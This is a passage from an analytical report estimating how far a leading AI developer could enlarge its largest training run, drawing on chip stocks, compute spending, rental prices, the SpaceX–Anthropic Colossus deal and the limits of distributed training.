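| End of 2026, Grok 4 | 1.3e30 | 1.3e29 | 5e26 | 250 |
| End of 2026, central estimate | 1.3e30 | 1.3e29 | 1.2e27 | 100 |

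The headroom is now about a factor of 100, and it has not shrunk since 2022. Davidson's lower figure was 1,000, but he started from PaLM when he should have started from GPT-4, which puts the 2022 headroom at about 100. If his figure of 1,000 had shrunk steadily towards the level he expected in 2030, it would now be about 90, which is why today's headroom seems to fit his forecast.

The 2022 rows also include gaming cards, while the later ones do not, because Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI chips. Gaming cards would be of little use in a large training run, so Davidson's capacity figure was too high for this purpose, though it is hard to tell by how much. The 470,000 H100e of Nvidia AI chips estimated above could perform about 1.5e28 FLOP in a year, which would leave a quarter of Lohn's 2e28 for gaming cards, but both numbers are rough. If gaming cards instead made up most of the total,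 the real headroom in 2022 was well below 100 and has grown since.

Davidson's method also overstates the headroom at every date, because it compares the actual compute of a run with what chips could do at their full rated speed. At 35 per cent utilisation, 30 per cent of the late-2026 stock would perform about 4.4e28 FLOP in four months. That is 37 times the central estimate for the largest run and about 90 times the compute used for Grok 4. The factor of about 100 for the whole stock over 100 days already allows for utilisation. It matches the last row of the table only because Davidson uses a smaller fraction of the chips and ignores utilisation, and these two differences happen to cancel out.

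A hundredfold jump would be harder for his single buyer today. If quarterly sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chipmakers will have sold about 29 million H100e during 2026. Nvidia accounts for more than 60 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022. If it had the same share of sales in 2026, a buyer who took half of Nvidia's output would get about 9 million H100e. In 100 days these would perform 2.7e28 FLOP, about 55 times Grok 4's training compute but only a little over 20 times the central estimate.

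The buyer could also get its chips from a supplier other than Nvidia. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. If Google had put that quarter's shipments into a single run, the run would have reached about 6e27 FLOP in 100 days, five times the central estimate.

### More chips instead of a larger share

Davidson's growth rates apply only after wake up. The chip market suggests that at least part of wake up has happened, which makes it harder to explain the flat share by saying that wake up is still to come. The world's AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in the latest year for which Epoch AI has figures. Computing power per dollar rises about 1.35-fold each year, so the quantity of chips bought, in Davidson's sense, grew roughly 1.9-fold. He had expected about 1.25-fold growth after wake up and thought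 anything above 1.5-fold would be surprising.

His figure covered all the world's chips, and AI chips can grow faster by displacing other chips. Davidson had noticed this in the AI chip market, and expected growth to slow once AI chips made up most of the industry's production. There may be early signs of that slowdown. According to Epoch AI, the capacity that chipmakers add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown much more slowly since. Epoch AI also sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant.

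So far, the growth that Davidson expected from a rising share has come from a larger stock of chips. This counts against his premise that developers will concentrate chips in one run once they see what AI is worth. They valued AI enough to buy chips faster than he thought possible, but they have used most of them for other things. This is weaker evidence about what a government would do, or what a company would do if it believed one very large run would put it decisively ahead.

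The fast growth of the stock also means that developers gain less from reallocating compute. The stock grows 2.6-fold a year, or tenfold in about two and a half years, so a developer that wants a run ten times larger can wait that long and keep its share constant. If factories reach their limits and growth slows to the rate Davidson expected, the wait would be more than four years, even with chips still improving. Raising the share would then be much more attractive than it has been since 2022.

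## Why developers keep the largest run small, and what enlarging it would cost

A company that wants to make money has good reasons to keep most of its chips out of the largest run, because it needs them for paying customers, experiments and other models.

### How developers divide their compute

Anthropic devotes a larger share of its computing to research than OpenAI, which split its own roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025. Epoch AI estimates from press reports of Anthropic's finances that the company spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training that year and $2.7 billion on inference. The gap widened in the first half of 2026, when Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of that went to research and development and less than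 a third to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives some detail about the company's research compute. In the week of 13 to 20 July, research and development driven by AI systems took about 12 per cent of that compute and safety work about 6 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If research took 60 per cent of Anthropic's total compute that week, these would be about 7 and 4 per cent of the total. A single week is a small sample, since the proportions must shift whenever a large run starts or ends.

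Final training runs made up around a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. That was about 7 per cent of its total cloud bill of $6.8 billion, and it was split among several models. Epoch AI found that final runs were also a minority of research compute spending at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.

| Developer and period | Research and development | Serving customers |
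|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5bn, including about $0.5bn for final runs | about $1.8bn (the remainder) |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half of $16.3bn | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | more than half of $8.9bn | less than $3bn |

### What competes with the largest run

Computing used to serve customers brings in revenue immediately. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion, or more than $5 for each dollar it spent on that computing, up from about $1.70 in 2025. Taking a chip away from serving customers therefore costs Anthropic about three times as much revenue per dollar of computing as it did a year earlier.

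Developers have a reason not to use nearly every chip for inference, because customers leave for better models. *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a digest of an interview with Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, describes even ordinary consumers switching as soon as a new version of the company's Opus model appears. According to the digest, Anthropic keeps a minimum amount of compute for model development even when this makes customers harder to serve. That minimum is for research in general, so a large run has to compete with other research for chips.

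Experiments are the main competing use of compute. Developers test changes to data, network design and training methods on small models to predict what will work on a large one. An Anthropic researcher interviewed in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* describes passing useful results to the people who decide on the big runs, to reduce uncertainty before the company commits the compute. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, makes the same point in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*: a developer wants to be sure of its algorithms before it commits to a long and expensive run.

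Experiments are a better use of money than a larger run as long as they keep finding improvements. Suppose a developer plans a $5 billion run and first spends $500 million on tests that make the training recipe 30 per cent more efficient. The run then produces what would have cost $6.5 billion under the old recipe. The improvement also carries over to later models, whereas the compute used in a run can't be reused.

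Skipping this work can waste a large run. Grok 4's pretraining used more data than any earlier model's, according to Transformer, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks xAI tried to get results by spending heavily because good algorithms are harder to come by. Other differences between the companies could also explain Grok 4's performance, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

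A developer also trains several models at once. It sells large models for difficult work and small ones for cheap, fast answers, and replaces them every few months. A company that put all its training chips into one run for 100 days would have none left to update its other models. It would also have only one chance to get the data and method right. A flaw that showed up only at full scale would waste months of training capacity, while the same flaw in one of five smaller runs would waste a fifth as much.

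### Trading training for inference

Ege Erdil argues in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* that developers should use similar amounts of compute for training and inference. He starts from the coincidence that the two already seemed to be about equal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the company generated about 100 billion tokens (fragments of text) a day, or 36 trillion a year. Leading models at the time were trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and each token takes about three times as much compute to process in training as in inference, so training one of these models took as much compute as about 30 trillion tokens of inference.

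Erdil's explanation is that a developer can substitute computing used in training for computing used to answer queries, and vice versa. It can train a small model on an unusually large amount of data, which takes more computing in training but less for each later answer. Or it can use less computing in training and improve the weaker model's answers by letting it reason at length, or by generating many answers and choosing the best. In a 2023 review, Villalobos and Atkinson concluded that each such technique typically cuts computing on one side by about a factor of ten and raises it on the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. Erdil simplifies this by treating the two factors as equal.

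A developer that uses 1 zettaFLOP (1e21 FLOP) for training and 100 for inference could increase training tenfold to 10 zettaFLOP and cut inference tenfold to 10, with no change in the quality of answers. Its total compute would fall from 101 zettaFLOP to 20.

The general rule allows for uneven trades. Suppose that raising training compute by β orders of magnitude (factors of ten) lets the developer cut inference by α orders of magnitude. If it spends T on training and I on inference, a small shift towards training adds a cost proportional to βT and saves an amount proportional to αI. At the cheapest split the two must be equal, which gives

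training's fraction of the total = α / (α + β).

If one order of magnitude of training compute can replace one of inference compute, training should get half the total. If it can replace two, training should get two thirds. Erdil checks the second case with a budget of 300 zettaFLOP. Starting from an equal split, a developer can shift towards training and reduce the total to 283 zettaFLOP at the same quality. Starting from 200 for training and 100 for inference, the same shift raises the total to 315. The best split would give one side ten times as much compute as the other only if one order of magnitude on that side could replace about ten on the other, and Erdil finds no evidence of a trade that uneven.

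He thinks the conclusion is most likely to fail if the techniques run out, so that a developer has made its models as cheap to run as it can and still spends most of its compute on inference. He also leaves out memory limits that may affect inference more than training, the falling price of future computing, and developers' uncertainty about demand.

The argument leaves out experiments, which is a bigger problem for predicting the largest run. In 2025 OpenAI roughly balanced inference against all research, but the trade-off applies only to the final runs that produce its models. In 2024 those runs cost about $0.5 billion, against about $1.8 billion for inference. If the two traded off evenly, the cheapest way to get the same quality would have been to spend about $0.95 billion on each. That would have saved OpenAI roughly $0.4 billion in total while less than doubling its spending on final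 runs. This estimate is crude because a model keeps serving customers after the year it is trained, but it suggests that the parity argument supports only a modest rise in the largest run's share.

Erdil's argument also gives developers a reason not to spend far more on training than on inference. If a developer spends one unit on each and then makes training ten times larger, it can cut inference to a tenth, but its total rises from 2 units to 10.1. This calculation holds model quality fixed, so the argument doesn't cover a developer that spends more on training to get a much better model.

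### GPT-5 as a choice of a smaller run

Each earlier GPT model had been roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI instead used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which had met with disappointment when OpenAI released it in February 2025.

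Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year and would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for a run of 1e27 FLOP. The run would have occupied about half of its chips for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible", since the company also had to serve users and run experiments. By one estimate, inference alone took 44 per cent of its compute.

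The run may have been even less practical than that. Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI's fleet had about 384,000 H100e at the end of 2024. By the reference conversion, 1e27 FLOP takes about 330,000 H100e for 100 days, or 86 per cent of that fleet. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could have cut the H100e needed by up to half.

OpenAI also had an alternative to a huge pretraining run, since reinforcement learning on an existing model had begun to give comparable improvements for a tiny fraction of the cost. Waiting another year for more chips might have produced a better GPT-5, but competitors' new models put OpenAI under pressure to respond, so it chose the model it could have ready by the summer.

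Both reasons were partly temporary. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's fleet had grown to about 1.74 million H100e, and the same run would have taken only 19 per cent of it. Reinforcement learning had also become expensive. In 2025, Epoch AI's researchers thought spending on it could keep growing at the same pace for little more than a year. You expected the next pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP in 2027, which fits Nesov's guess that Anthropic will start a slightly larger one in January. GPT-5 is therefore good evidence that developers will shrink a run when something else gives better value, but weaker evidence that they will keep runs small once chips are plentiful.

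### The price of a larger run

One million H100e running for 100 days use 2.4 billion chip-hours. The cost depends on the rental contract. Epoch AI reports that one-year rentals of H100s fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024, and assumes that Anthropic paid an average of about $1.95 per H100e-hour in 2024. OpenAI's price in 2025 was similar if its fleet grew at a constant percentage rate from 384,000 to 1.74 million H100e. The fleet would then have averaged about 900,000, and a cloud bill of $16.3 billion comes to about $2.07 per H100e-hour.

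Two dollars per H100e-hour is therefore a fair price under long contracts, but a developer in a hurry would pay more. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026. According to the company's filing, this costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts. SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, charges Anthropic $1.25 billion a month for capacity at Colossus 1, under a contract that either side can end with 90 days' notice. That is about $8.60 per H100e-hour if the site still has the 200,000 H100e it had in early 2025, or $5.70 if it has grown to 300,000. The table uses $6 as a rough price for capacity at short notice.

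| Size relative to today's central estimate | FLOP | H100e for 100 days | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $6 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2e27 | 400,000 | $1.9bn | $5.8bn |
| 2.5 | 3e27 | 1 million | $4.8bn | $14bn |
| 10 | 1.2e28 | 4 million | $19bn | $58bn |
| 100 | 1.2e29 | 40 million | $192bn | $576bn |

The last row is only an illustration, because nobody could rent every AI chip in the world at anything like the ordinary price.

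The leading developers can afford the run of one million H100e. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. At $2 per H100e-hour, the run would cost about half of what Anthropic spent that quarter. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At threefold growth, OpenAI would spend about $49 billion on compute in 2026.

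Anthropic could also raise money from investors. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposes selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. That would pay for about 12 runs of one million H100e at the long-term price, or four at the short-term price. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as its test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of leading developers' compute.

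A tenfold larger run would seriously strain developers' finances. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at about $100 billion in July, which is about $27 billion per 100 days. The run would cost 70 per cent of that 100-day revenue at $2 an hour, and more than twice that revenue at $6. A hundredfold larger run would cost more than the two companies' combined revenue even at $2 an hour.

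Rent is the right measure only for chips that a developer has to hire for the purpose. When it moves chips it already has, the rent stays the same, and the cost is whatever those chips would otherwise have done. At Anthropic's average for the first half of 2026, and $2 an hour for computing, each H100e-hour spent on customers brought in about $11. Suppose a developer with the same economics took half of its million H100e from customers and half from research:

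- **Customers:** 1.2 billion chip-hours at $11 each is about $13 billion of lost revenue.
- **Research:** 1.2 billion chip-hours at $2 each is $2.4 billion. This is a minimum, since the developer presumably thinks its research is worth at least what it pays for the chips.

The total of roughly $15.5 billion is about three times the rent. Taking all the chips from research would cost at least $4.8 billion, so a developer would take chips from research first. The loss could be much larger if giving up those experiments delayed its next model.

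The $11 is an average. A company could start by restricting free users or customers who pay little, so the first chips it took from inference would cost less than $11 an hour. But some of the paying customers it turned away would move to a rival and stay there, so the company would keep losing revenue after the run ended.

### If one run seemed decisive

All of this assumes that the developer wants a good return on its chips. The calculation changes if its leaders believe that one run would put them permanently ahead. If they valued that lead at $1 trillion, a $15.5 billion run would be worth it even if it raised their chance of getting the lead by only 1.6 percentage points. A trillion dollars is small compared with the tens of trillions a year that Davidson expects from advanced AI.

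Ordinary shareholders might not be able to prevent Anthropic from enlarging its largest run. Anthropic's founders will together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters after the share sale, according to the company's filing, and a trust with no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board. The company's legal form also requires it to balance profit against a public purpose. Rao's minimum for model development shows that its managers already accept worse service for customers to build better models.

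Creditors are a stronger restraint. Dina reports that banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing $63 billion of chips that Anthropic will lease from 2027, and that the chip maker Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses if Anthropic defaults. A company that turned away most of its customers for three months would have trouble paying for the chips it was using, but a company could still gamble a few billion dollars without much danger.

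It is less clear whether a developer seeking a decisive lead would choose one enormous run. The 1.6 points would have to exceed what the same chips would achieve in experiments, or in a run of the same size a year later. If AI systems can do much of the research, a developer in a race may prefer to run more of them and give them more experiments. Anthropic already uses a noticeable amount of compute this way, with 12 per cent going to AI-driven research.

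Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, also target research as a whole. They want to slow AI development by moving compute away from all research that makes models more capable, both final runs and experiments. In their illustrative example, such research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of a developer's compute, and customers' share rises from 19 to 51 per cent. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay runaway AI-driven progress by a year.

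A state would be freer to ignore the commercial costs. It needs no revenue from the chips and could compensate the companies and customers who lost them. But it would depend on developers for a tested training recipe and would face the same risk of a flaw that appears only at full scale. Starting quickly by taking chips away from experiments would increase that risk.

The commercial balance is therefore a weak barrier to a run a few times larger than today's, which a leading developer could pay for out of one quarter's revenue. For a tenfold increase, the developer's leaders would have to believe the run was worth more than months of research and much of the company's income. No developer's leaders have visibly acted on such a belief so far, although several have said for years that AI will transform the world. This is only modest evidence that the balance will hold, because until recently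 no single run within their reach looked likely to be decisive.

If a developer moved its chips from experiments to one run, even its customers might not notice, because their service might not change. Larsen and Dean propose that developers regularly disclose how they use their compute and that independent auditors check the figures. Disclosures that listed final runs separately from experiments would show the shift while the run was still under way.

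## Which chips one developer could redirect

A leading developer could pay for a training run several times larger than today's, but it can redirect only the chips that it controls or can get from someone else. It has the most control over the cluster that its current training run occupies. It has progressively less control over its other research chips, the chips that serve its customers, those of its parent company or the company it rents from, and any other chips for rent.

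### Owners and users

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google owned the most, about a quarter of the total, largely because it designs its own TPU chips.

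Counting chips by owner gives very different results from counting them by user. Amazon owns the chips at its Indiana campus, but Anthropic uses them. Use is the better starting point for estimating how many chips a developer could suddenly redirect, because a tenant with a whole cluster can usually decide whether to use the chips to train a model or answer questions. Ownership matters when the tenant wants more chips than it has rented.

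In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of the chips that five developers were using at the end of 2025. The median estimates total 6.1 million H100e, or 38 per cent of the 16 million then working. OpenAI has the highest median, at 1.74 million, though Google DeepMind may have had more.

The quality of the evidence varies a lot between developers. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimated its number of chips from this figure. If OpenAI meant the power of whole buildings and not just the computing equipment, its fleet would be up to 30 per cent smaller than estimated. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied partly on an internal OpenAI memo, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Most of xAI's chips were at two sites in Memphis that outsiders have studied closely, so its range is narrow. The ranges for DeepMind and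 for Meta's frontier laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, are wide because nobody outside Google and Meta knows how those companies divide their chips internally.

The table shows the size of the training run each fleet could complete in 100 days, assuming that all its chips could work together at 35 per cent utilisation. On that basis, one million H100e could complete a run of 3e27 FLOP.

| Fleet at the end of 2025 | Million H100e (90% interval) | 100-day run on the whole fleet (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 | Multiple of a 1e26 run | Half the fleet, as a multiple of Grok 4 |
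|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Google's working chips | about 4 | 1.2e28 | 24 | 120 | 12 |
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 5.3e27 | 10.5 | 53 | 5.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 4.8e27 | 9.6 | 48 | 4.8 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 3.6e27 | 7.2 | 36 | 3.6 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 3.0e27 | 6.0 | 30 | 3.0 |
| xAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 1.9e27 | 3.7 | 19 | 1.9 |

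The size of the jump depends more on the baseline chosen than on the uncertainty about any developer's fleet. Half of Anthropic's chips could have produced a run 18 times larger than 1e26 FLOP, the level that most of its 2026 models stayed below. The same run would have been about six times larger than Nesov's figure for Fable 5.0 and less than four times larger than Grok 4. A developer whose own runs have been small can therefore far exceed them while raising the world record only modestly.

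These fleets have grown since. When Epoch AI wrote in May, some outside forecasts put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. Epoch AI took this to mean roughly another fourfold increase in computing power, which would bring OpenAI to about 7 million H100e. OpenAI's plan to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026 suggests a lower number. At $2 per H100e-hour, that would pay for an average of 2.9 million H100e over the year and, if the fleet grew steadily, a little over 4 million at the end of it.

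With 4 to 7 million H100e, OpenAI could do a 100-day run of 1.2e28 to 2.1e28 FLOP. That is 10 to 18 times the central estimate for today's largest run, or 5 to 9 times if OpenAI used half its chips. If Google still has a quarter of the working stock, it has about 10 million H100e, enough for a 100-day run 25 times the central estimate.

### Chips the developer already directs

The cluster already in use for the largest run can't be redirected to make that run larger. The central estimate is that this cluster has about 400,000 H100e and is used for 100 days.

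A developer can most easily add the chips it uses for other research to a training run, since no customer or landlord has to agree. Its own researchers would object because their experiments would stop, but its managers can overrule them. The half of OpenAI's compute that went to research came to about 870,000 H100e at the end of 2025, enough for a run five times the size of Grok 4's.

The developer also decides what its inference chips do, but customers notice when it moves them to other work. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic could not keep up with demand even with all its inference chips in use. It counted use of Claude between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time more heavily against subscribers' limits, according to Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*. A developer could use limits like these to free chips for training without turning anyone away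 completely. The limits also show that Anthropic had little slack, at least at the busiest hours. Chips that stood idle at night would have been of little use to a pretraining run that needs them around the clock.

Some inference for a developer's models runs on chips that the developer does not direct. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and runs them on its own hardware. OpenAI receives some of the revenue, but it could not order Microsoft to stop serving those customers and train a model instead. Counting these chips would raise OpenAI's total by about 25 per cent, or 50 per cent at most, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Anthropic's by roughly 25 per cent. The fleet estimates probably exclude these chips, as they should when measuring how much compute one developer could redirect.

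### Parent companies and landlords

Google and Meta each have far more chips than their AI laboratories use. Half of Google's AI chips go to its cloud business, and its laboratory, DeepMind, shares the other half with services such as recommender systems.

Google's management could quickly settle a dispute over chips between DeepMind and another internal user, but taking chips from cloud customers would mean breaking contracts, including those with Anthropic and Meta. At the end of 2025, a training run on the half of Google's working chips outside the cloud business could have been 12 times the size of Grok 4's. Google could have approached 24 times, the figure for all its working chips, only by cutting off customers, although some of the cloud half ran Google's own models and would have been easier to take.

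Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, some of them not yet installed. It needs these chips for both its frontier laboratory and its recommender systems, which earn a great deal of money. Meta credited AI recommendations with much of a 30 per cent annual rise in the time people spent watching Instagram videos. But late in 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made frontier AI a priority and promised the laboratory as much compute as any competitor had. Epoch AI thinks Meta may have shifted its chips significantly towards frontier work as a result. Meta also signed large rental deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, which suggests that even Zuckerberg preferred renting more chips to taking too many from the recommenders.

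OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent. They can ask the companies that rent them chips for more, but those providers have other customers, often under long contracts. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop large models themselves, and Google competes directly with both companies. A provider that believed one run would be decisive would have little reason to help a customer do it first.

### How Colossus 1 changed hands

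The largest known transfer of working chips from one developer to another took place in 2026. xAI, which became part of SpaceX in February 2026, had built the Colossus 1 data centre in 2024 to train its Grok models. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would rent the whole data centre, giving it access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts "within the month". Epoch AI estimates the site's capacity at about 300,000 H100e, roughly half of xAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

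Anthropic needed the chips urgently. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage had grown at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, when the company had planned for tenfold (Axios, *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, 2026). xAI had more chips than it needed. Fortune (2026) quotes an estimate that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on course for more than $40 billion.

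SpaceX also had a technical reason to rent out Colossus 1. The site had an ageing network and several generations of Nvidia chips, and SpaceX had trouble connecting it to two other campuses more than ten miles away, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). By then SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, at the newer Colossus 2, according to its share prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). The deal is therefore weaker evidence that a developer would give up its best cluster, because xAI had found these chips hard to use and had partly replaced them.

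The deal soon expanded to include part of Colossus 2. By June it covered about 325,000 chips at $1.25 billion a month, or about $5.30 per chip-hour. The fee was lower in May and June while SpaceX brought the capacity into service. The price per H100e was also lower than $5.30, because each of the Nvidia Blackwell chips installed at Colossus 2 counts as about 2.5 H100e. If Colossus 1 provided 300,000 H100e and the other 105,000 or so chips were Blackwells, Anthropic rented about 560,000 H100e at roughly $3 an hour each. Dividing the whole fee by Colossus 1's chips alone overstates the price, at $5.70 or more.

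Anthropic used the chips for inference. It said the new capacity would go to subscribers of its Pro and Max plans, and on the day of the announcement it doubled their five-hour usage limit for its coding tool. Its head of compute, Tom Brown, also wrote that the Colossus chips would be used for inference, according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). The most prominent reallocation of the year thus moved a cluster built for training to serving users, whereas a jump in the largest run would require moving chips to training.

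The deal could still have helped Anthropic train larger models. A developer that rents chips to serve customers can move some of its existing inference chips to research without making those customers wait longer. This works even if the rented site's network is too poor for a large training run, as long as it is good enough for inference. Anthropic has not said whether it moved chips this way, and its shortage in the spring suggests that serving customers took up most of the first chips.

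Anthropic's compute rental from SpaceX kept growing. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. In October Anthropic disclosed that it expected to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month from December, and up to $120.5 billion in total over terms that run into 2029. SpaceX had received about $5.0 billion in the third quarter from a single unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. If Bloomberg is right, around half of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure that quarter went to a supplier it had not used before May.

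SpaceX's large customers reportedly pay $10 to $12 an hour for a Blackwell chip. At those rates, $3.1 billion a month would rent 350,000 to 425,000 Blackwells, or roughly a million H100e. Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, so it may have nearly doubled its fleet in seven months by renting from SpaceX alone. A million H100e could do a 100-day training run 2.5 times the size of today's central estimate. Many of these chips were probably new, though, so only part of the increase came from chips already doing other work.

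SpaceX can also take the chips back. Its prospectus describes the rentals as a way to earn money from unused capacity that it could later reassign to its own projects. It told the US securities regulator that, if Anthropic left, it could easily find other customers or use the capacity for its own models. Neither side can cancel the two agreements before January and March 2027 respectively, but after that either can cancel with 90 days' notice. A recall is less likely because SpaceX would lose rental income. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that renting compute to the two companies now brings in more than half of SpaceX's revenue.

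### The limits of the rental market

Demand from Anthropic and OpenAI also affected what everyone else paid to rent chips. In April 2026 SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that rents for H100s had risen 40 per cent, and described a rush to rent chips from both large and small cloud companies. Epoch AI put the year's rise in rental prices at about 30 per cent by May and named the two developers as the most likely cause. If both fleets were growing fourfold a year, together they added about 1.2 million H100e in the first quarter. A training run ten times the size of today's central estimate would need 4 million H100e for 100 days, so a developer that tried to rent them all at once could expect prices to rise far more steeply.

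Rental prices kept rising into the autumn. Between August and October, the price of an H100 reserved in advance from Amazon rose from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour, according to IntuitionLabs, and the smaller provider Runpod raised its price from $3.29 to $3.99. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median advertised price for the newest generation of chips reached $5.45 in November, compared with $2.12 two years earlier, although the mix of chips and providers in the sample changes from month to month.

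Rental prices vary too much for a single figure to describe the market well. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual H100 rentals at specialist cloud companies stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. In late November a different index put the H200, which has more memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, at $6.53. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put Blackwell B200s at $9.52 an hour at that time, which is about $4 per H100e-hour. A price of $6 per H100e-hour at short notice is therefore towards the upper end for small orders, but nobody knows what an order for millions of chips would cost.

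By late November the shortage showed signs of easing. SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX had cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, and that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. Neither company had confirmed this, according to 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026). More chips may soon be available. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a JPMorgan forecast that chip makers will ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026, and new American rules that stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in South-East Asia could free others. A glut would make a sudden jump in the largest run's share easier, because a developer could rent idle chips without displacing other customers.

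The H200s that Anthropic reportedly gave up indicate roughly how much the open market can offer at one time. SpaceX is said to be advertising them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour each, so renting them all for 100 days would cost $600 million. In that time they would perform about 1.5e26 FLOP, an eighth of the central estimate for today's largest run. A developer that wanted a run ten times the central estimate would need 80 batches of this size, or an agreement with one of the few companies that own millions of chips.

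## Whether redirected chips could work as one training run

The estimates of how many times larger than today's largest run each developer's fleet could go assume that all its chips would work together as well as those in a normal run. In practice a fleet is spread over many data centres, contains several kinds of chip, and includes sites whose networks suit serving users better than training. How much these limits reduce the possible increase in run size depends mainly on how often the chips have to exchange data. Pretraining requires far more data exchange than reinforcement learning does.

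### How a run divides its work

Training proceeds in steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of tokens, calculate a correction for every weight (together, these corrections are called the gradient), and apply the corrections to the weights. Each step starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so the steps have to happen one after another, and chips working on the same step have to combine their results before the next can begin.

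Engineers divide the work within a step in three ways, and large runs usually combine them. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. The groups exchange gradients once per step and average them, which keeps the copies identical.

Tensor parallelism divides the model itself. Each layer consists mostly of multiplications of large tables of numbers, and several chips share each multiplication. The chips must combine their partial results before the next multiplication starts. Epoch AI counts four multiplications in a typical layer, and each batch passes through the layer forwards and backwards, so there are eight exchanges per layer in every step. Inside a server with eight chips, one multiplication and its exchange take at least 14 microseconds.

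Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different groups of chips, and each group passes its results to the group holding the next layers. This takes fewer exchanges than tensor parallelism, but the later groups are idle until the first results reach them.

Distance limits tensor parallelism much more than data parallelism. A signal in optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so a message between chips 1,000 kilometres apart takes 5,000 microseconds, more than 350 times as long as the whole multiplication inside a server. Tensor parallelism therefore has to stay within a small part of one data centre. Data parallelism needs only one exchange per step, and a step of a very large run can last several seconds, so it can work over long distances if the links can carry the gradient, which is as large as the model.

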